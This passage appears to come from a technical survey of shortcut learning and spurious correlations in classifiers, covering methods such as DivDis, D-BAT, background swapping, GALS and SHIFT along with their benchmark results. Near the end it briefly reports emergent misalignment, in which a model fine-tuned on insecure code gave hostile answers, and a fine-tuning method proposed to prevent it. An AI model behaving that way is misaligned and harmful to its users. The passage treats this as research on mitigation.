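| Random tenth, balanced by group | 92.7% | 71.7% |

On Waterbirds, the random tenth has about 24 counterexamples. Worst-group accuracy fell by 19 points, but average accuracy fell by only about one, so the network still learned to classify most images well. The balanced tenth did better than the full set, so removing aligned images can help by itself. The digit results are harder to interpret because average accuracy on the random tenth also fell, from 76.0% to 24.8%, and the result for the balanced tenth had a spread of almost 14 points.

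The share of counterexamples alone is a poor predictor of a network's accuracy, because the training method also matters. With 0.5% counterexamples on coloured digits, Park and colleagues' pruning method reached 93.4% average accuracy, compared with 62.4% for ordinary training.

### From complete correlation to none

Lee and colleagues varied the correlation directly, using the paired images of digits and vehicles. Their mix ratio r is 0 when the digit matches every label and 1 when the training images have the same distribution as the target images, in which digit and vehicle are unrelated. They define only these two ends of the scale, so converting r to λ takes an assumption. If a fraction r of the training images comes from the target distribution, half of that fraction are counterexamples, and

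λ = r/2.

On this reading, 99.5% alignment corresponds to r = 0.01 and the standard Waterbirds training set to r = 0.1.

DivDis scored over 75% at r = 0, where ERM, JTT and group DRO did no better than guessing. It trains two classifiers to disagree on unlabelled target images, then uses a few labels to choose one. Its access to images of the missing combinations gave it information the other methods lacked. At higher ratios, the task becomes more like ordinary classification and DivDis loses its advantage. Most debiasing benchmarks fall in the lowest tenth of this scale, so the experiment is more informative about the two extremes than about where the threshold lies.

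In another test, Lee and colleagues used versions of Waterbirds and CelebA in which the spurious feature predicted the training label perfectly, and gave each method between 4 and 128 labelled target examples. ERM added only examples from the missing groups to its original training data, DFR retrained the last layer on a balanced set, and DivDis used the labels only to choose between its two classifiers. DFR needed far fewer labels than ERM to reach a given accuracy, and DivDis did better with four labels than either did with 128. On Waterbirds, 128 counterexamples would be 2.7% of ERM's training set. A few labels can therefore be enough to choose between two rules a model has already learned, but far too few to teach a network a new one.

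### The effect of pretraining

A network that already favours the true feature should need fewer counterexamples. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Learning Which Features Matter*, using versions of the language model RoBERTa pretrained on different amounts of text.

Warstadt and colleagues built 20 classification tasks, each of which paired a grammatical feature with a surface feature. In one task, every positive training sentence has its main verb in the "-ing" form and contains the word "the", while negative sentences have neither property. They trained the models on such sentences and tested them on others in which the two features pointed to opposite labels. The score was the correlation between the model's predictions and the grammatical labels, so 1 means that the predictions always matched the grammatical feature and −1 that they always matched the surface feature.

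Warstadt and colleagues first checked that the models could learn each feature when only that feature predicted the label. Nearly all could, except that models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on two of the four grammatical features. They left out the combinations that failed this check, so the remaining results mostly reflect which features a model tends to use, not which ones it can learn.

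They then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 training sentences with counterexamples. The table shows where the grammatical rule began to overtake the surface rule across all 20 tasks combined.

| Words of pretraining text | Counterexample share at the transition | Number of counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Transition incomplete even at 1% | More than 100 |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% | 30 to 100 |
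| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion | Already under way at 0% | Sometimes none |

When a grammatical feature and a surface feature both predicted every label, the model with the most pretraining often used the grammatical one. It was the only model that usually ignored the word "the" in this setting. But it still used the surface feature in many cases, depending heavily on which two features were paired. Most of the models relied on grammar over sentence length without any counterexamples, but capitalisation was much harder to overcome. When irregular past-tense verbs were paired with capitalised words, the 30-billion-word model needed ten counterexamples, and the models with 100 million and 1 billion words needed a hundred.

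The amount of text may not be the only cause. The 30-billion-word model was a single public model trained on a wider range of sources, and Warstadt and colleagues allowed smaller networks for the smaller text collections.

RoBERTa is also much smaller than today's language models. The trend suggests that current models would need even fewer counterexamples on these tasks, but that is an extrapolation. Warstadt and colleagues note that RoBERTa still relies on surface features when a task requires grammar, meaning and world knowledge together. Predicting text also teaches grammar fairly directly, and there is little reason to expect the same benefit for something that pretraining never covered.

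### Wrong labels

When counterexamples are rare, wrong labels can easily outnumber them. Suppose 10 of 10,000 training examples are counterexamples and another 100 are aligned examples with the wrong label, such as a cow on grass labelled "camel". The animal rule and the background rule both predict "cow" for this image, so the image can't be used to distinguish between them. But if JTT's first network relies on the background, its predictions will differ from the labels on all 110 examples, and about 91% of its error set will be mislabelled.

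Giving these examples more weight increases the penalty for using the background, but also for ignoring the wrong labels. If each counts 20 times, the weighted error is 18.2% for the background rule and 16.5% for the animal rule. Without the wrong labels, the figures would be 2.0% and zero. The second network can remove most of the remaining loss only by memorising the mislabelled images, and if it can do that, it can also memorise the ten counterexamples.

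A larger weight makes the problem worse. If each example in the error set counts 100 times, the animal rule has a weighted error of 47.9%, higher than the 47.3% of a rule that reverses the background cue and labels every animal on grass a camel.

A given rate of wrong labels does more harm when λ is smaller. If a fraction q of the labels is wrong, mislabeled examples make up roughly q/(q + λ) of the error set. With 1% wrong labels, that is about 16% at λ = 5%, half at λ = 1%, 67% at λ = 0.5% and 91% at λ = 0.1%.

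The selection method of Fazla and Hashemi has a similar weakness, because it first looks for examples that a biased network fits badly. If it found exactly these 110 examples and filled the rest of a 1,000-image selection with correctly labelled ones, counterexamples would rise from 0.1% to 1% of the images, but wrong labels would rise from 1% to 10%. A person could do better by picking the ten real counterexamples out of the 110 images, which is far less work than checking all 10,000.

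The percentage of counterexamples needed therefore varies from case to case. Someone who gets poor results with 0.5% counterexamples can collect more data from the same source, give the counterexamples more weight, train for longer, correct the labels, use a model that memorises less easily, or start from a better pretrained model. If the source contains no counterexamples, only changing the model or its pretraining is likely to help out of these steps, and then only if the new model happens to rely on the true feature.

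## Can disagreement between models reveal the true feature?

A hospital that wants to use an X-ray classifier usually has radiographs of its own patients, even if nobody has labelled them for the task. Similarly, someone with labelled photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand might have unlabelled pictures that include some cows on sand. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background give different answers for those cows, so a training method can use the unlabelled pictures to tell the two rules apart. It can't use them to determine which rule is right, because that requires labels.

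DivDis ("diversify and disambiguate"), the method by Lee and colleagues from the last section, trains classifiers to disagree and then uses a few labels to choose one.

### How DivDis works

The classifiers share one network and differ only in their last layer, or head. Each training step uses a batch of labelled source images and a batch of unlabelled target images. Every head learns to predict the source labels. On the target images, training pushes the heads towards statistical independence, so that knowing one head's answer gives no information about another's. The full loss is

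Σ L(fᵢ) + a Σ I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) + b Σ KL( p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y) ).

L(fᵢ) is the ordinary loss of head i on the source images, and ŷᵢ is that head's answer on a target image. The second sum runs over pairs of heads, and a and b set the strength of the two penalties. I is the mutual information between two heads' answers:

I(ŷ₁; ŷ₂) = Σ p(u, v) log [ p(u, v) / (p(u) p(v)) ], summed over all pairs of answers u and v.

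The last term penalises a head whose mix of predictions on the target images differs from an expected mix p(y), usually the mix of labels in the training set. Without this term, a head could be independent of all the others by predicting "camel" for every target image.

Suppose the four combinations of animal and background are equally common in the unlabelled photographs. If both heads use the animal, they predict (cow, cow) half the time and (camel, camel) half the time. Independent heads would predict each of these pairs a quarter of the time, so the mutual information is log(½ / ¼) = log 2, or about 0.69. If one head uses the animal and the other uses the background, all four pairs of predictions are equally common, as they would be for independent heads, so the mutual information is zero.

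| Pair of heads | Target images on which they agree | Mutual information | Do both fit the training labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and animal | 100% | 0.69 | Yes |
| Animal and its exact opposite | 0% | 0.69 | No |
| Animal and background | 50% | 0 | Yes |
| "Cow" only for a cow on grass, and "camel" only for a camel on sand | 50% | 0.08 | Yes |

The head in the second row always gives the opposite answer, so it disagrees as much as possible but uses the same feature. This is why the method uses independence instead of plain disagreement. The two mixed rules that also fit the training photographs (last row) are nearly independent, but each gives one of its answers to three-quarters of the target images, so the last term of the loss adds a penalty of 0.13b for each head. The animal and background heads have no penalty for dependence or for uneven answers.

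### Choosing a head

Nothing so far determines which head is right. DivDis ranks the target images by how much the heads' predictions differ, a person labels the top ones, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most of them right. If one head uses only the animal and the other only the background, a single labelled cow on sand is enough to show which head uses the animal. Labelling random images is less efficient, because both heads classify a cow on grass correctly. With the four equally common combinations, there is a 6% chance that four randomly chosen images are all aligned, in which case their labels can't distinguish the heads.

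Lee and colleagues also prove a bound for imperfect heads. To pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to label

m = 2 (log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

random target images, where Δ is the gap in target error between the best head and the next best. For an animal head and a background head, Δ is ½, and the formula gives about 35 labels for 95% confidence. Twenty heads with the same gap would need about 53. The bound is loose, since five random labels would be enough for two perfect heads, but it shows that extra heads add little to the labelling work if the best one stands out.

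In the test with paired digits and vehicles, one label was enough to find the better head when DivDis chose which image to label. With randomly chosen images, 32 labels were enough. In the last section's comparison with Deep Feature Reweighting and ERM, DivDis performed much better than both, even when it chose images at random. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because DivDis also trained on unlabelled target images, which the other two methods did not use.

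A person can sometimes choose the right head without any target labels. Lee and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image behind a prediction, to a training image of a digit and a vehicle. Both heads gave the same answer, but one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Anyone who knows the task is about vehicles can pick the right head from the highlighted regions.

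### Results under complete correlation

The table gives worst-group accuracy on the benchmarks without counterexamples. DivDis used two heads and 16 target labels.

| Task | Label and spurious feature | ERM | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | Bird; background | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| CelebA-CC-1 | Mouth slightly open; lipstick | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| CelebA-CC-2 | Attractive; smiling | 41.1% | 68.5% |
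| CelebA-CC-3 | Wavy hair; high cheekbones | 71.9% | 67.1% |
| CelebA-CC-4 | Heavy makeup; big lips | 23.0% | 73.5% |
| MultiNLI-CC | Relation between sentences; negation | 22.8% | 71.5% |

An ordinary ensemble of two separately trained models scored 34.8% on Waterbirds-CC, and using target labels to choose between the two raised this only to 36.0%. Choosing between the models helps little if both rely on the background, so most of DivDis's gain must come from training the heads to differ.

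The exception is wavy hair, where DivDis did worse than ERM and much worse than group DRO, which scored 83.7%. ERM probably relied mostly on hair already, in which case making the heads disagree could only lower accuracy.

DivDis had access to counterexamples in all of these tests. On Waterbirds-CC, its unlabelled images were the standard validation set, in which half the images are counterexamples. The results therefore show that counterexamples are useful even when almost none of them have labels, but not that a method can work without them.

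DivDis is easier to tune than the methods that look for counterexamples in the training set. Lee and colleagues found that settings with high accuracy on held-out source data also tended to have high worst-group accuracy on the target. On standard Waterbirds, DivDis scored 85.6% when they chose settings by worst-group accuracy and 81.0% when they chose by average accuracy, a much smaller drop than JTT's 24 points. On standard CelebA, it scored 55.0% either way, far below the 81.1% that JTT reached when tuned by worst-group accuracy.

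They also used DivDis to detect collapsed lungs in real chest X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition. For patients without a drain, the AUC rose from 0.717 with ERM to 0.737 with DivDis. This small gain required some knowledge of the spurious feature, because they sampled the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain.

### Training a second model to disagree

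Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time. It trains separate networks one after another instead of several heads at once. The first network, f₁, learns by ERM. The second, f₂, learns from the same labels with an added penalty on each unlabelled image,

−α log [ p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ],

where p₁(0) is the probability that f₁ gives to class 0, and so on. The bracket is the probability that the two networks would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If both give 0.99 to the same class, the penalty is 3.92α. If they give 0.99 to opposite classes, it is only 0.02α.

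Suppose f₁ has learned the background rule and the unlabelled photographs show only cows on sand and camels on grass. f₁ predicts "camel" for the cows and "cow" for the camels, so f₂ lowers its penalty by predicting the correct animal in both cases. The penalty therefore works like a set of correct labels for the combinations missing from training. Pagliardini and colleagues prove this for two binary features that both match every training label. If f₁ had learned the animal rule instead, f₂ would learn the background rule, so somebody still has to choose between the two models. In the experiments, the team used a labelled validation set in which the spurious feature was random.

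D-BAT was tested under complete correlation with small networks. In one version, the unlabelled images came from the same distribution as the test images. In the other, the unlabelled images showed different classes. For example, when the task used digits joined to pictures of cars or trucks, the unlabelled images were digits joined to pictures of things other than cars and trucks, such as frogs and cats.

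| Training images | ERM | D-BAT, unlabelled test images | D-BAT, unlabelled images of other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Digits joined to clothes | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digits joined to vehicles | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

(For the coloured digits, the last column is for a task with only five digits, on which ERM scored 27.1%.)

The second network started from random weights, so pretraining can't explain these results. It learned to recognise vehicles, whereas ERM learned only digits from the same labels. The last column shows that there is still some gain when the unlabelled images don't contain the exact combinations missing from training, though for vehicles most of it disappeared.

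Pagliardini and colleagues also tested Modular Risk Minimisation, the method that prunes an ordinarily trained network, on images that each join a zero or one to a seven or nine. When the spurious digit fully predicted the label, the method's subnetworks did no better than chance. This supports the earlier argument that mask learning fails under complete correlation. The team concludes that the network contained no useful subnetwork, but the method may have failed to find one that existed. Kirichenko and colleagues could still read the sevens and nines from a network trained on similar images.

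### Which unlabelled images help?

DivDis and D-BAT reward different things, so they work best on different unlabelled data. The following table is for unlabelled photographs in which the two animals are equally common, and so are the two kinds of counterexample.

| Counterexamples among the unlabelled images | Agreement between the animal and background rules | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
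| 0% | 100% | 0.69 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.49 |
| 25% | 75% | 0.13 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.69 |

With no counterexamples, the two rules give the same answer to every image, and neither method can separate them. As the share of counterexamples rises to 50%, the mutual information falls to zero, which is ideal for DivDis. Above 50% it rises again, because two rules that nearly always give opposite answers are not independent. The bottom row is ideal for D-BAT. Pagliardini and colleagues argue from this case that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity.

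In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) show that each measure is right for a different mix of images. They analyse points on a square, where the true boundary is vertical and the spurious one is horizontal. They assume the first model has learned the spurious rule, and use a version of DivDis that trains its classifiers one at a time.

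When half of the unlabelled points are counterexamples, this version of DivDis finds the vertical boundary. When all of them are, it finds a diagonal boundary, which correctly classifies only 75% of points spread evenly over the square. At 75% counterexamples, the formula gives a steeper boundary that correctly classifies 83% of them. D-BAT finds the vertical boundary when all the unlabelled points are counterexamples. When only half are, it learns the reverse of the spurious rule, which contradicts the training labels.

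This last result doesn't rule out D-BAT's good scores on test images whose spurious feature was random, because the proof assumes that both models are completely certain, which makes any agreement carry an infinite penalty. In practice α can be small. Suppose f₁ is certain about an aligned image and f₂ gives its label the probability p. The labelled copies of such images contribute −log p to the loss, and the unlabelled ones contribute about −w log(1 − p), where w is their relative weight. The sum is lowest at p = 1/(1 + w), which is 50% (no better than guessing) with w = 1 but 91% with w = 0.1. Counterexamples have no label to oppose the penalty, so even a small w can push f₂ towards the other feature.

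The right strength, α, is hard to know in advance. Pagliardini and colleagues used values from 0.000001 to 1, chosen with labelled validation data. Benoit and colleagues found that tuning α couldn't make up for unsuitable unlabelled data. On paired images of digits and vehicles, accuracy fell by up to 30 points as the mix of unlabelled data moved away from the one that suited each method best.

The benchmarks therefore favor DivDis. In the Waterbirds validation set, the background is unrelated to the bird, which is the mix that suits DivDis best. In a real target distribution, most cows may still stand on grass. If only 5% of examples are counterexamples, the animal and background heads have mutual information of 0.49, so the penalty would push them to differ in other ways as well.

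The unlabelled images can also introduce a new shortcut. If they come from a different camera, the second network in D-BAT could follow the background on pictures from the old camera and reverse its answer on pictures from the new one. It would then fit every training label and disagree with the first network on every unlabelled image without using the animal. DivDis would penalise this rule, since exactly opposite predictions share log 2 of information, but one of its heads could instead follow the brightness of the image whenever it detects the new camera. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the two sets of images apart is easier than learning a new feature. This is a serious worry for X-rays, because networks easily identify the source of a radiograph.

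Both methods did well on Camelyon17, a much larger dataset of tissue images from several hospitals, where the task is to detect tumours at a new hospital. With about 456,000 labelled and 600,000 unlabelled images, DivDis reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best other method that Lee and colleagues list. D-BAT reached 93.1%, up from 80.3% with ERM, and still reached 88.8% when its unlabelled images came from a hospital other than the test hospital. These results show that disagreement can help with large amounts of real data, but Camelyon17 was not designed to have a spurious feature that fully predicts the label.

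### Diversity without target images

Collecting unlabelled counterexamples may be impossible, for instance if the target hospital hasn't opened yet. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train a diverse collection of models on the training set alone. They compare the models' input gradients, which record how much a model's score would change if each part of its input changed slightly. For each pair of models, they add a penalty proportional to

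∇f₁(x) · ∇f₂(x)

at every training example. In a linear model the gradient is just the list of weights. Two models with weights (1, 0) have a product of 1, while a model with weights (1, 0) and one with (0, 1) have a product of zero.

This avoids the need for target images during training but still requires outside information. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that they postpone this requirement until model selection, which might use a small labelled set from another distribution or an expert's inspection.

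Two models can also have unrelated gradients and still use the same feature, for example if one looks at the grass on the left of the picture and the other at the grass on the right. When Lee and colleagues tested their own implementation of the method on Waterbirds-CC, it scored 33.4%, slightly below the ordinary ensemble. They used two heads, which made this a hard test for a method designed to train many models.

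A fairer comparison uses collages of four small images: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph from CIFAR-10. In training, each of the four predicts the label perfectly. The table shows the accuracy of the best model in each collection when only one of the four still predicted the label. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
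|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound for each feature | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| Gradient penalty, 16 models | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Gradient penalty, 16 models, larger images | 99.8% | 49.6% | 52.0% | 49.7% |
| DivDis, 4 heads, larger images | 96.5% | 73.0% | 69.2% | 52.7% |

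The gradient penalty learned the photograph better than DivDis did, even though only DivDis trained on unlabelled collages in which the four parts were unrelated. But the penalty stopped working when the collages were doubled in width and height, perhaps because more pixels allow more ways to use the same digit. DivDis handled the larger images better but hardly learned the photograph. If the photograph had been the true feature, none of its heads would have been a good classifier.

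Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks*, generate the missing images instead. They train a diffusion model, a network that learns to produce new images like those in its training set, on data in which several features all match the label. Some of its samples combine the features in new ways, such as hearts and squares in colours that those shapes never had in training. These samples are useful even without labels, because the disagreement penalty doesn't need them.

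They then trained 100 networks to disagree on these samples and classified each network by the feature it seemed to use. The next table shows the results for photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age all matched the training label. "DivDis-style" is a penalty adapted from DivDis, and "KL" rewards large differences between the networks' predicted probabilities.

| Penalty and images | Ethnicity | Gender | Age | Accuracy on correlated validation data |
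|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 93.1% |
| DivDis-style, real images | 92% | 8% | 0% | 90.3% |
| DivDis-style, generated images | 98% | 2% | 0% | 88.6% |
| KL, real images | 59% | 29% | 12% | 60.4% |
| KL, generated images | 54% | 21% | 25% | 58.8% |

Scimeca and colleagues conclude that generated images work about as well as real ones. Their diversity measures for the two were within 5%. But with the DivDis-style penalty, only two networks in a hundred moved away from ethnicity using generated images, compared with eight using real ones.

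The last column weakens the KL penalty's large apparent advantage. Average accuracy is 58.8%, close to guessing between two classes, even on data where every feature gives the right answer. The team assigned each network to the feature on which it scored highest, so a network that had learned nothing would still count as using one of the three, and some of the apparent diversity may just be failure to learn.

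### The number of heads and the choice of network

Training more heads may not help any of them find the true feature, as the cow and camel example shows. Three of the four rules that fit the training photographs are wrong somewhere. The background rule mislabels both missing combinations, one mixed rule calls both of them camels, and the other calls both of them cows. Any two of these rules agree on at most one combination, so three heads could learn them and count as diverse, even though none labels more than half of the missing combinations correctly. Benoit and colleagues prove a general version. For n unlabelled images and two classes, there can be 2n − 1 rules such that any two agree on at most half of the images and none is right about more than half. With 1,000 images, there can be 1,999 such rules.

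The theorem shows that such collections exist, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find them. DivDis often succeeds with two heads because networks learn some rules more easily than others. Once one head relies on the background, the next easiest rule may well be to use the animal. In the collages, the photograph was the hardest of the four features to learn, and four heads weren't enough to learn it well.

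The outcome therefore depends on which features the network learns most easily, which in turn depends on its architecture and pretraining. Benoit and colleagues tried both methods with many pretrained networks on Waterbirds-CC and on a dataset of household objects. The best network beat the next best by 10 to 20 points, but no single network was best on both datasets. ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of performance, since the network with the highest ImageNet score did badly in every case.

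More heads didn't close the gap. With the second-best network for each method, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC was:

| Method | 2 models or heads | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| DivDis | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% |

These figures assume that somebody always picks the best head, so a real user could do no better. DivDis's accuracy also fell as the number of heads grew towards 64.

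The best network can even change with the unlabelled data. In an experiment designed to show this, Benoit and colleagues kept the training images fixed and gave D-BAT two different sets of unlabelled images. With one set, a simple fully connected network scored 89.2% and a ResNet-18 scored 56.7%. With the other, the simple network scored 55.4% and the ResNet-18 scored 77.0%. A network that works well with one hospital's unlabelled images may therefore not be the best choice for another's, and checking would require labelled counterexamples from the new hospital.

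## Can knowledge of the spurious feature replace counterexamples?

Someone who collects photographs of cows and camels usually knows that changing the background never changes the label. That is enough to fill in both empty cells of the table, because a cow on sand is still a cow and a camel on grass is still a camel. Only the animal rule, out of the four that fit the training photographs, agrees with both cells. The training labels don't show that the background is irrelevant, but a person can build this knowledge into the images, the loss or the network.

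### Changing the background

In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) cut the birds out of the Waterbirds images and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They trained a network on 287 images, with each patch labeled as bird or background, to find the birds in the rest of the training set. Another network filled in the hole each bird left.

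During training, every bird appears on a randomly chosen background, so about half of the new images are counterexamples. Their labels are known, unlike those of counterexamples from a diffusion model, because the person has already decided that the background is irrelevant. The method doesn't need background labels, because it picks a class at random and takes the background from one of that class's images, and under complete correlation every waterbird image has a water background.

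The table shows results on Waterbirds when the training set has no counterexamples. An earlier method by Chang and colleagues also replaces backgrounds, but it needs a mask for every training image. Qwen3-VL is a large vision-language model that was not trained on Waterbirds, only instructed to ignore the background.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 33.4% | 68.4% |
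| ERM with heavy random changes to the images | 15.9% | 61.5% |
| Group DRO | 27.6% | 65.3% |
| Last layer retrained (DFR) | 15.1% | 60.1% |
| Chang and colleagues | 79.1% | 91.4% |
| Background swapping | 92.2% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-VL, told to ignore the background | 70.6% | 86.5% |

The random changes in the second row blend images together and alter their colours. They lowered accuracy on the worst group, so variety alone doesn't explain the success of background swapping. With the 240 counterexamples left in, background swapping beat DFR's 90.7% by a little over two points, so deleting them reduced its accuracy very little. However, Roder and Schweighofer used accuracy on validation data to decide when to stop training. If they used the standard Waterbirds validation set, its counterexamples may have helped all the methods that trained on Waterbirds.

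Another option is to leave the trained model unchanged and hide the background only when it makes a prediction. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) did this for 1,000 Waterbirds test images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 70.5% to 78.1%, but accuracy on each of the two easiest groups fell by about nine points. The method also needs a reliable mask for every new image.

### Penalising attention to the background

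Heat maps of the pixels that influence a network's predictions often show when it relies on the background. *Attention IoU* (2025) trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which 50% to 100% of the birds were on their usual background. As this share rose, worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21%, and the heat maps shifted from the bird to the background.

Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, penalise a classifier for using the wrong pixels. Their method, GALS, gets its guidance from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images to match pictures with text. Given the phrases "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird", CLIP produces a map A for each training image, with values near 1 where it finds a bird and near 0 elsewhere. The classifier then minimises

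classification loss + c · |∂f/∂x · (1 − A)|,

averaged over the training images, where c sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly, so the second term is large when the classifier is sensitive to pixels outside the bird.

The linear example shows why this can work without counterexamples. Its inputs are (3y, y), with the spurious feature first, and its derivatives are the weights. If we know that the first feature is spurious, the penalty becomes c|w₁|. At the start of training, the classification loss increases w₁ with a gradient of magnitude 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which shrinks as the margin grows. Any c above 1.5 keeps w₁ at zero, so the model has to get its whole margin from the true feature.

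Petryk and colleagues tested GALS on a fully correlated version of Waterbirds, with 3,694 landbirds on land and 1,101 waterbirds on water. They generated new composite images for it instead of deleting the counterexamples. The classifier was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The attention branch network in the table learns its attention from the class labels alone.

| Method | Average over the four groups | Worst group |
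|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.8% | 34.3% |
| Extra weight on the rarer class | 70.5% | 34.8% |
| Attention branch network | 72.2% | 41.6% |
| GALS | 79.7% | 56.7% |
| CLIP, without training on Waterbirds | 73.2% | 43.5% |
| Linear classifier on CLIP's features | 68.4% | 32.2% |

GALS raised worst-group accuracy by 22 points to 56.7%, which is still only slightly better than guessing between two classes. The last two rows show that training CLIP on the correlated labels lowered its worst-group accuracy. CLIP had too little knowledge of the two classes to classify the birds well, but its general knowledge of birds was enough to guide another network's attention.

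The team then changed the task to recognising the background, while keeping the same training images and labels. They replaced "bird" in the prompts with phrases such as "nature scene" and "landscape", and relabelled the validation and test images. Worst-group accuracy on this task was 72.9% with ordinary training and 80.2% with GALS. The prompts can therefore steer the network towards either of two tasks that have the same training labels.

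The validation set also seems to have affected the results. A prediction on a counterexample can be right for only one of the two tasks, so a single network's average accuracies on the two tasks can add up to at most 150%. The averages for ordinary training were 69.8% and 86.75%, which add up to 156.6%, so the two tasks must have used different networks. The training data were identical, so something else made the networks differ. Most likely, the team chose them using validation images labelled for the task, half of which are counterexamples.

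*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) used boxes drawn around the birds instead of maps from CLIP, and also improved worst-group accuracy on both tasks. *PARIC* (2025) reports that GALS itself reaches 95.7% accuracy on waterbirds and 96.8% on landbirds. If PARIC's test set had the usual mix of backgrounds, accuracy must be at least about 91% in every group. This is far above the 56.7% that Petryk and colleagues reported, so the two evaluations probably aren't comparable.

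### Removing features from a language model

Text has no background to cut out. An alternative is to find the spurious feature inside the network and switch it off. This is difficult with individual neurons, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each internal activation x as a sum of a few features out of a large dictionary:

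x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε.

Each vᵢ is a direction that ideally has one recognisable meaning, fᵢ is how strongly that direction is active, b is a constant, and ε is what the autoencoder does not capture.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use these features in a method called SHIFT. They estimate how much the classifier's performance on the training data would change if each feature were set to zero, and select the features with the largest effects. A person then looks at text that activates each selected feature and decides whether the feature is relevant to the task. SHIFT sets the irrelevant features to zero, and the classifier can then be retrained on the same data without them.

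Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted every label. The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They found 67 influential features and judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women.

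The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table gives accuracy for profession, the intended label, and for gender, the unintended one. The ideal accuracy for gender is 50%, because it means the predictions are unrelated to gender.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group (profession) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
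| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

(Concept bottleneck probing classifies a biography only by how closely the model's representation of it matches a list of chosen concepts.)

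The two accuracies imply that the original classifier got about 99% of the aligned examples (male professors and female nurses) right, but only about 25% of the counterexamples (female professors and male nurses). SHIFT changed these figures to about 93% and 85%, and retraining raised them to about 95% and 91%. Retraining on fully correlated data didn't restore the reliance on gender, because the removed features stayed at zero.

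The person's choice of features was as good on average as a choice made with labelled counterexamples, and better on the worst group. The test was favourable, however, because Marks and colleagues had designed it around gender and knew what the unwanted feature would be. They also tried SHIFT on neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

Later work has repeated the experiment. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used more specialised autoencoders and gained another 1.7% in profession accuracy. It chose how many features to remove based on profession accuracy on a development set, but that accuracy is informative only if the set contains counterexamples. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) used a different method to find the influential features and got results comparable to SHIFT's on three language models, with gender accuracy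 close to 50%.

### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

SHIFT removes features after the classifier has learned to use them. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which removes them while the model is learning. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, describe how it works. Somebody first identifies a direction u in the model's activations that corresponds to an unwanted concept. At each training step, the method then replaces an activation h with

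h − (h · u)u,

where u has length 1. The model can't lower its loss by using what has been removed, so the training examples still produce an error for the other features to correct.

One use is to prevent emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned on code with hidden security flaws gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues explain this as shortcut learning. Every training example contains insecure code and also reads like the work of someone malicious, so the data fit either "write insecure code" or "be malicious". When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as teaching material, the misalignment didn't appear.

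Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that CAFT removes too much, because the model may need the concept for legitimate reasons. They leave the activations alone and block only the part of each weight update that would strengthen the model's reliance on the concept. If u and v are the output and input directions of the concept in one layer, the gradient g becomes

g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ.

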